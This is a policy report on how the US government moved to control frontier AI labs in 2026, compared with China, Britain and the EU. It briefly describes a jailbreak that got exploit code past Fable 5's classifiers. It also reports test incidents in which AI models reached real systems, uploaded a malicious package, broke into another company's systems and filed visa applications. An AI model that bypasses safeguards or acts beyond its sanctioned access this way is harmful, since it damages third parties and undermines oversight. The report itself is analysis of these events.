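On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

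Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, Fortune (2026) reports. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, responded by calling a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder.

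Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and wouldn't explain the threat. At about 5:20 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By around 10 p.m. users had lost access.

#### The legal power

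Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national, wherever they were, could use either model. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department had never before used the act's power over emerging technologies in this way, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

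Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also applied to many of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it blocked Americans as well. The encryption export rules of the 1990s had similarly affected customers in the United States.

The Commerce Department usually lists controlled goods in public regulations, but it can also tell a company by private letter that particular exports need a licence. It has often done this for chip equipment going to China, in letters that name specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the Fable order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

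It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Fable's customers send the model text over the internet and get answers back, without receiving a copy of it. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover this kind of remote access. Four House members, two from each party, also asked whether Lutnick had followed the 2018 act's procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which includes public notice. Their letter, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published on June 18, had twelve questions, including whether freely available models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access.

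#### The two sides

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model had found were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a product on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases by any lab. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent,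 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. In one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders with Amazon's report could check it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

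The government's general worry was still reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert, and only safeguards keep Fable's users from the same abilities. The company also expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. An official who heard about a bypass two days after the launch couldn't know how much else it unlocked. This could justify a short pause for Fable, but not for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted defenders.

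#### How it ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, and on June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company promised the government earlier access to important models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

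Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Four weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out using his own order to require such approval. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

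Axios quoted a person familiar with the Fable order calling it "a de-facto licensing regime." That was a fair description of how the strongest models were treated in those weeks, although the process lacked the published criteria and decision deadline of an ordinary licensing system.

### Accidents in testing and an unpublished framework

From late July, several labs disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents by September 9. Its models had been told the task was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. OpenAI also reported a breach. In August Meta became the third lab to report one, according to Fortune (2026), after a mistake by the outside testing company Irregular gave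 its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. The model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes. Google later confirmed similar incidents.

The June order did little about accidents like these, because it dealt with who sees a model before customers do, and the damage happened during testing. Longer testing before release could lead to more of them unless somebody also sets standards for how testers isolate a model.

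On August 3 the White House announced it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials met the next day with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports. The officials said they wouldn't publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*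 (2026).

Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign agencies could see what the NSA considers dangerous. But those reasons don't justify keeping the basic rules secret, such as how long a review takes and what happens if a model does worryingly well.

A columnist at Semafor compares the framework to a secret method of approving medicines, but suspects that officials don't yet have much to hide because the science of testing is new. In that case, outside experts could have helped improve the tests.

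### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that several AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on safety. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the principles included reviewing internal controls, detecting problems with the technology, reviewing risks internally and using outside auditors, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The White House didn't release the full details that day.

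Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. They understand each other's products, and they have some reason to keep watch, because one lab's accident could bring regulation on all of them. But a company can also report a competitor's problem just to hurt the competitor, and the Fable case shows how much damage a few phone calls to the White House can do. Outside auditors could help separate real dangers from such complaints, if they are independent of the companies that pay them.

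The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

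An intelligence chief normally coordinates the spy agencies. Clayton now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

The group adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the group's leaders divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the September accord, and Michael is building a system for labs to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. According to the White House, the group didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

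The leaders still warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Enforcing the warning requires legal authority, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the group is concentrating on existing law. Michael has vowed to use export controls, but the Commerce Department issues the licences and isn't represented among the four leaders.

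The problem with Michael's reporting system is that labs would send accounts of their own accidents to an official whose department buys their products and can blacklist them, as it did Anthropic. American pilots send their confidential safety reports to NASA rather than the aviation regulator, partly so that they will be honest about mistakes. A civilian testing centre with no contracts to award could receive the AI labs' reports in the same way, and CAISI already works with the labs.

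On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use only. Under the June order, a developer may show the government a model still under development. But the 30-day review applies only when the developer plans to release the model, so a lab that used a dangerous model only for its own research could avoid that review. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

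### Who led, and with what authority

| Step | Lead body | Legal basis | Binding on companies? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Commerce Department | Defense Production Act | Yes, but only to report | The order was, the companies' reports weren't |
| Testing agreements, from August 2024 | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Agreements with each company | No | Some results, until mid-2026 |
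| Objection to wider Mythos access, spring 2026 | White House | None apparent | No | Only through the press |
| Executive order, June 2 | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding which models count | The president's authority over agencies | No | The order is, the tests are secret |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls, June 12–30 | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act | Yes | Only through the press and Anthropic |
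| Voluntary framework, August | White House with the agencies named in the June order | June order | No | No |
| Accord, September 29 | President and AI companies | None | Only "morally" | In outline |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October | Director of national intelligence | The president's authority, and existing laws | It has made no new rules | Members and main tasks |

The table gives some evidence that authority shifted from civilian to security agencies. In 2023, the Commerce Department was in charge. In 2026, the NSA director decides which models need review, the intelligence chief chairs the main policy group, and a Pentagon official is building the reporting system.

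CAISI has meanwhile weakened. In April its director lost the job within days of starting. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, less than the Pentagon's top AI officials might spend on a single contract. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

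But there is a good deal of evidence that security agencies have not simply taken over. CAISI tested the Fable safeguards. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions reports that CAISI will have a "crucial" role in the voluntary framework. The June order also put Treasury and CISA, both outside the Pentagon, alongside the NSA.

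Two of the Force's four leaders come from civilian agencies, and Clayton, a lawyer, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. His intelligence office has no general power to regulate companies, and no security agency has the power to license models. Ferguson's FTC can take a company to court for deceiving its customers, so if the group relies on existing law, the FTC may matter more than its chairman's place in the group suggests.

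The Commerce Department, a civilian body, took both of the binding steps in the table, but it relied on laws about defence production and exports. No federal law specifically covers the release of a dangerous AI model, so a federal official who wants to stop a release quickly has to describe it as a national security problem, whatever the actual danger. This probably explains part of the drift towards security agencies, even if those agencies had no plan to take over. At the state level, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

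The shift towards the White House is easier to establish. Presidential staff handled the Fable alarm and the framework, Trump announced the accord, and the Force answers to him and Wiles. Much of the process also moved out of public view. Neither change amounts to military control, but both fall short of civilian-led governance, which would need rules that a legislature passes and courts can apply.

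Congress has had proposals that would provide some of this. A bill dated June 22 (House Science Committee, 2026) would establish the testing centre by law, so a president couldn't abolish it with a signature. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a broader draft bill on frontier AI. In the autumn, opponents blocked a bill in the Senate.

After the November elections, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called on the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The Democrats take the majority in January, about a month before the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out.

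## China, Britain and the European Union: the same interest under other institutions

During 2026, American decisions about AI moved towards the White House and the security agencies. Any government might react this way to a technology that can break into its computers, or the cause may have been American institutions, especially a Congress that had passed no law on frontier models. China, Britain and the European Union face the same technology with different institutions, so comparing them with the United States is a rough way to tell these explanations apart.

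### How China steers companies it doesn't own

Most of China's leading AI labs are private. The Cairo Review describes the government's approach as "state steering", in which officials influence what the labs do without owning them. Officials have so many ways to do this that they rarely need to take over a company.

China's government uses national plans to tell ministries, provinces and state banks what to support. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. An "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, an approach close to what Ding recommends.

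China's registration rules are stricter than anything in the United States. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, many of them about politics, and the model must refuse at least 95%. This is the kind of approval before release that Trump ruled out, but China designed it mainly to control what people read, while the NSA's tests measure hacking ability.

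The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and got one of its three board seats. DeepSeek's first outside funding seems to have followed a similar pattern. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported in May that the first money came from the government. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Yellow's *DeepSeek Lands $7.4B But State Fund Claims Sole Voting Rights*. The national AI fund reportedly contributed only about 1 billion, or roughly 0.3% of the company at its new valuation, according to MEXC. Yet the fund was the only outside investor with voting rights, and the only one free to sell within five years.

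These details come from unnamed sources, relayed by minor outlets. If they are right, the fund can't outvote Liang, but it has a formal say that much larger investors lack. By contrast, the US government took a much larger stake in Intel but few rights.

Government purchasing can build an industry as well as supply the state. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on Chinese AI firms, government contracts and local unrest. It found that unrest led local authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, that these purchases reduced later unrest, and that the firms with contracts became more innovative. The study is strong evidence about cameras and policing, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which have many more private customers.

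China's newest tool is control over people's travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had long had such rules for people in sensitive state jobs. General exit rules that took effect in September let officials stop citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving the country. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), a Singapore-based analyst said that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

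Later that month the Chinese authorities extended the limits on leaving the country to some executives' spouses and children, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the purchase.

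### Why a takeover could hurt the labs

A lab's value lies largely in its staff, who may leave or stop trying if the state takes over. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese labs also need commercial customers, contact with researchers elsewhere and the freedom to try different designs. A nationalized lab might get more computing power from the state but still fall behind because its managers have to wait for officials' approval.

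Travel limits make it harder for staff to leave, which might make a takeover easier. They could also persuade ambitious young researchers to move abroad before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious political or safety incident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and direct instructions to come before formal state ownership. This is an informed guess, since the Chinese government does not need to announce its limits in advance.

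### How much the centre controls

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that China's effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, is becoming more centralized. It says that a 2018 meeting of the Communist Party's leaders put the national AI plan into operation, that Beijing and several provinces began their own projects from 2020, and that the AI+ plan made related targets part of national policy.

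In an older view of Chinese politics, called "fragmented authoritarianism", policy emerges from bargaining among ministries, provinces and firms. Bartley argues that this view has become less accurate as the Party treats more technologies as security matters. He still describes a hybrid system, in which local governments and private firms face pressure from the centre but keep some autonomy.

Ownership data support the hybrid view. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces Chinese business ownership, found that Tencent had invested in all five start-ups known as the "AI tigers" while building competing models. A government that wanted a single national champion would probably not have arranged this. WireScreen also traced 18.1% of the Beijing company of Moonshot, a leading lab, to eighteen government bodies, none of which appeared on its direct share register. These bodies may want a good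 return rather than control, since the largest holder is the national pension fund, with 7.4%, and the smallest is a district asset office, with 0.1%.

Evidence of DeepSeek's official ties needs similar care. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China's AI Ambitions* notes that the company's Beijing arm helped draft a plan for data-security standards, which shows real access to officials. It also notes that an affiliate was a national "high-tech enterprise", but this shows little because hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms have that status.

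In September 2026 China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, two of China's best labs were relying on an American model while their government was trying to reduce such dependence. Beijing seems to have firmer control over who may leave, who may buy a company and what a public chatbot may answer than over daily work inside the labs.

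### What the Chinese army wants

China's policy of military-civil fusion is supposed to let the armed forces benefit from civilian research and industry, and vice versa. Contract data suggest that the military's ties to Chinese technology companies are more limited than American officials sometimes imply when they talk as though every such company already worked for the army.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers using 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had been founded after 2010. The suppliers reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than any other group, but only about three each. State-owned companies still led AI-related defence procurement. Military-civil fusion has therefore brought in many new suppliers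 without replacing the old defence industry.

Chinese military writers describe three overlapping stages of modernization, as CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* explains. Mechanized forces rely on vehicles and firepower, while "informatized" forces use computers and networks to find targets and coordinate attacks. In "intelligentized" war, AI would help make decisions and control many weapons. RAND (2026) calls this a top priority of Xi Jinping, China's leader, in the effort to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. Some Chinese officers foresee a battlefield "singularity", when fighting becomes too fast for people to follow. An article in Lawfare points out that keeping a human in charge could then look like a weakness.

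The Chinese army's procurement documents show more practical goals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of its requests for proposals and found wide interest in AI for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many requests had short deadlines, which suggests cheap experiments with existing technology. Hegseth took much the same approach in his memorandum, which set 30-day deadlines.

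One possible motive for China's turn to military AI, Xi's distrust of human commanders, has no close American equivalent. Purges have removed five of the six men he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, and an essay in War on the Rocks argues that both the purges and the turn to AI reflect that distrust. This is plausible, but the army's interest in AI is much older than the latest purges, and armies whose leaders trust their generals want AI too.

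The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved with the military, whereas Anthropic has had engineers working inside the NSA. This difference may matter less than it seems, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. A military supplier can build on them without DeepSeek's permission and without signing a contract that could include limits like Anthropic's. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University say a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

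### Did AlphaGo change what Chinese officers wrote about?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Many Chinese officers took notice, and a leading military journal published a summary of a workshop about the match. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, concern about Western AI after AlphaGo contributed to Beijing's decision to support the field strongly.

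In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao tested this idea using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. The number of articles about AI might have risen after 2016 anyway, so Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without the event.

The researcher takes several series that the event shouldn't have affected, such as the yearly number of articles on other subjects, and gives each a weight. The weights are chosen so that the combined series follows the real one as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in any later year is then:

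effect = actual number − weighted average of the comparison series

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined series matched the actual count of AI articles until 2015, but in 2017 the combined series reached 100 and the actual count was 180. The estimated effect for 2017 would be 80 articles.

Xiao reports "a significant increase" in the Chinese army's AI publications after AlphaGo, but the dissertation's summary doesn't give its size. Xiao's reading of the texts also supports the claim that the military saw DeepMind's success as a sign of American power.

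The method controls for anything that affected all the subjects equally, such as a general growth in military publishing, but it can't easily separate the effect of AlphaGo from that of other AI news in the same period. Machine learning was improving quickly everywhere, and the Pentagon had announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014. The 2017 national plan also gave officers a career reason to write about AI, though AlphaGo may have helped bring that plan about. Articles also take little effort to produce, so an increase in them is better evidence of attention than of military strength.

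Still, the study is better evidence for the security dilemma than a list of dates is. A company's success at a board game seems to have changed what a foreign army studied, although nobody had designed the program as a weapon. The Chinese officers counted DeepMind as American because Google owned it, even though it was based in London.

### Britain: a civilian institute with intelligence advisers

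Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI lab, in 2014, when Britain had no special law for reviewing such sales. Since 2022 ministers have been able to block or undo AI takeovers on security grounds, as Beijing did with Manus, but by then DeepMind had been American-owned for eight years.

The British government's main response to frontier AI was to set up a testing body. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer. The model used earlier in this report comes from her thesis on states, firms and researchers.

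Intelligence officials were involved from the start. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and the deputy national security adviser. It also included academics such as Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. This let the intelligence agencies offer their expertise while a science ministry ran the organization.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Ministers said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and planned closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, but it stayed in the same civilian department. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to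 explore the use of AI in public services, so Britain was also becoming a customer of a company whose models it tested.

The institute isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. Several leading companies promised in 2023 to let governments test their models, but access was patchy at first. By the end of 2024 the institute was testing new models jointly with CAISI's forerunner. It publishes much of its work, including its testing software, but keeps some dangerous findings private.

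Britain's arrangement is closer to civilian-led governance than the American one, at least in who runs it. But even a well-designed institute can do little without access to the models, and Britain's access depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and, increasingly, of the US government. As written, the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to British officials too.

### The European Union: rules and money without an army

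The European Union has stronger legal powers over AI companies than Britain has, but much weaker powers over defence. Under its treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, leaves out military uses. Most EU spending on AI therefore has to serve research, industry or public services, though a separate fund supports defence research.

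The act presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of such models must test them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission, the EU's civilian executive, can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing, though courts can review the fines. This is roughly the legal process that Anthropic said it wanted after the Fable order, but it is unclear whether the Commission could use it quickly enough in an 18-day emergency.

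Rules can't give Europe its own supply of frontier AI. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, reported in 2024 that about 70% of important general AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. Three American companies had about two-thirds of Europe's cloud computing market. By Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic, this reliance is a strategic weakness even while the suppliers are friendly. In June 2026, European companies lost access to Fable because of a safety dispute in Washington that they had no part in.

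European leaders use the term "sovereign AI" for models, data centres and chips that no foreign government can switch off. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Most of the money was to come from private investors, who had pledged €150 billion. Of the total, €20 billion would go to a few very large computing centres. Individual countries have gone further in defence. France's armed forces, for example, have an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French company.

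Full independence is probably out of reach for most countries. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper written in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically control every part of the supply chain. Späth recommends that other countries choose their suppliers carefully and keep alternatives, which he calls "managed dependency". They can often do this because freely available models have tended to catch up with the best ones within months. Ukraine has more than 200 companies working on AI-powered drones, although it has no frontier lab.

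Stanford researchers discuss a "third stack", in which middle powers would combine open models with hardware from several countries. This approach would work less well if the leading labs pulled far ahead. Many of the best open models are also Chinese, so Europe could end up replacing one dependence with another, although a downloaded model keeps working if its maker cuts off support.

The second paper in Xiao's dissertation argues that states tend to use economic pressure when their leverage is about to disappear, and gives Russia's gas cuts during Europe's search for other suppliers as an example. If the same holds for AI, Europe might be most exposed just as its alternatives start to look credible.

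### Technology, politics and dependence

| | United States | China | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | White House, with a growing role for security agencies | Communist Party and central ministries, with local governments | Science ministry, with intelligence advisers | European Commission; member states for defence |
| Main tools | Purchasing, export controls, voluntary testing | Plans, registration, small shareholdings, travel limits | Voluntary testing, review of takeovers | Binding rules, fines, money for computing |
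| Dependence on foreign labs | Low | Fairly low for models, higher for chips | High | High, despite Mistral |
| What is secret | Hacking tests, the voluntary framework | Most military use and much official guidance | Some test results | Companies' confidential filings; national defence work |

China, Britain, the European Union and the United States all want to know early what the best models can do and to have a supply that nobody can cut off. Since they differ so much politically, this shared interest probably comes from the technology and from rivalry. *Technology as Statecraft* (Hu, Zhang and Galligan, 2025) describes a study that found a similar pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, where governments invested more in AI infrastructure when their elites saw stronger foreign competition.

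Political institutions explain more about the means governments use. China can stop an engineer at the airport, while the European Union has to pass a law and defend its decisions in court. Britain's institute deals with the same hacking risks as the NSA but remains in a civilian ministry, which is the best evidence that those risks don't require a defence agency to be in charge. Washington's shift towards security agencies therefore looks at least partly like an American choice.

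Dependence on foreign labs complicates this conclusion. Britain and the EU have had less opportunity to use a frontier lab for military work because they have few or none of their own. If a British company built the world's best hacking model, GCHQ might want a much larger role. The four cases also influence each other, so they aren't independent evidence. The United States created its testing institute alongside Britain's and later dropped "safety" from the name, as Britain had.

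The Chinese evidence is the weakest part of the comparison. Published tenders leave out secret projects and show what officers asked for, which may differ from what they received. The reports about travel limits relied on anonymous sources, and Ghosh (2026) wrote in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the first of them. Official statements that military AI will stay "safe, reliable, controllable" are evidence of little beyond policy language.

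Even public material gets less attention than it should. In January 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper published a full-page article on artificial general intelligence and war. According to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), a partial English translation appeared only a year later and contained errors. Foreign analysts who find no sign of close ties between Chinese labs and the army may be right, but such ties would be among the first things Beijing kept secret.

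## Forecasts and proposals about state control of AI labs

Years before the disputes of 2026, a few people predicted how far the US government would go to control AI companies. Their forecasts are worth checking because the forecasters couldn't adjust them to fit later events. More recently, politicians and commentators have argued about whether the government should partly or fully own the labs.

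### Three forecasts

Leung made the earliest of these forecasts, in July 2019. She expected the government to restrict AI exports, though she doubted the restrictions would work well for software. She thought AI companies would split over military work, and that those willing to sell to the military would mostly be companies the public paid little attention to, such as established defence contractors. She also expected researchers to lose influence, although Google's staff had pushed the company out of Project Maven only a year earlier.

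Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a bolder forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He found it "strikingly plausible" that companies would build artificial general intelligence by 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to become the United States' "most important national defense project", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He thought the government would be running a project to build it by about 2027 or 2028, much as it had run the Manhattan Project. He also warned that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

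Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, disagreed with him later that year. It expected "soft nationalization", in which the government would gain control of the labs gradually, through measures such as security rules, limits on customers and small shareholdings, and take them over only as a last resort. Several of the companies involved were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business, so a takeover would sharply lower share prices and start major legal fights. American officials also tended to believe that private competition produced better technology.

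These obstacles might not stop a government that feared superintelligence enough. The two 2024 forecasts therefore differ mostly on how frightened officials will become, and how soon.

### A scorecard

| Forecast | Made | What would count as a hit | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung: the state uses export controls on AI | 2019 | New controls aimed at AI | Chip controls from 2022, and the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hit |
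| Leung: these controls work poorly on software | 2019 | Rivals get equivalent software despite long-lasting controls | The Fable order lasted only 18 days | Undecided |
| Leung: the state presses firms to serve defence | 2019 | Officials punish a firm that refuses | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic | Hit |
| Leung: firms split, and the willing ones are less visible | 2019 | Famous companies refuse and obscure ones sell | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI and Google made deals | Half right |
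| Leung: researchers lose influence | 2019 | Staff protests no longer stop military contracts | Google returned to military work, but many AI workers still campaign for limits | Probably a hit |
| Aschenbrenner: a government project to build superintelligence | 2024 | A state-run programme that takes in the leading labs' research, by the end of 2028 | No such programme is publicly known | Undecided |
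| Aschenbrenner: key breakthroughs leak to China | 2024 | Good evidence of a major leak by June 2026 | Successful spying would probably be secret | Hard to score |
| Convergence Analysis: control without ownership | 2024 | Binding orders to labs while no lab is nationalized | Both are true | Hit so far |

Leung's correct predictions are less impressive than they look. The Commerce Department had already asked for comments on controlling a long list of AI technologies in November 2018, so she was partly predicting that a process would continue. She took more of a risk in expecting the government to apply export rules to researchers inside the United States, as the Fable order later did to Anthropic's foreign staff.

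Her mistake about which companies would be willing to sell may be more useful than her correct predictions. She reasoned that famous companies would worry more about public opinion, but in 2026 some of the best-known companies in the world signed up. Anthropic, the company that refused, had been the first to put such models on classified networks. A company's decision seems to have depended more on its leaders' beliefs than on its fame.

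Leung also listed ways AI might be an exception. Firms might become too powerful to control, the state might organize them far more successfully than she predicted, or researchers might gain influence after all. Listing these was honest, but a reader who counted them as forecasts could credit her with predicting almost any outcome.

Convergence Analysis's forecast is also easy to match to events. Its measures range from ordinary regulation to nearly complete control, so almost any government action short of a takeover would fit, and Biden's reporting rule was already in force. Its prediction that the government would by default avoid holding back American AI development was riskier, and it fits poorly with the blacklisting of one leading American lab and the recall of that lab's newest model.

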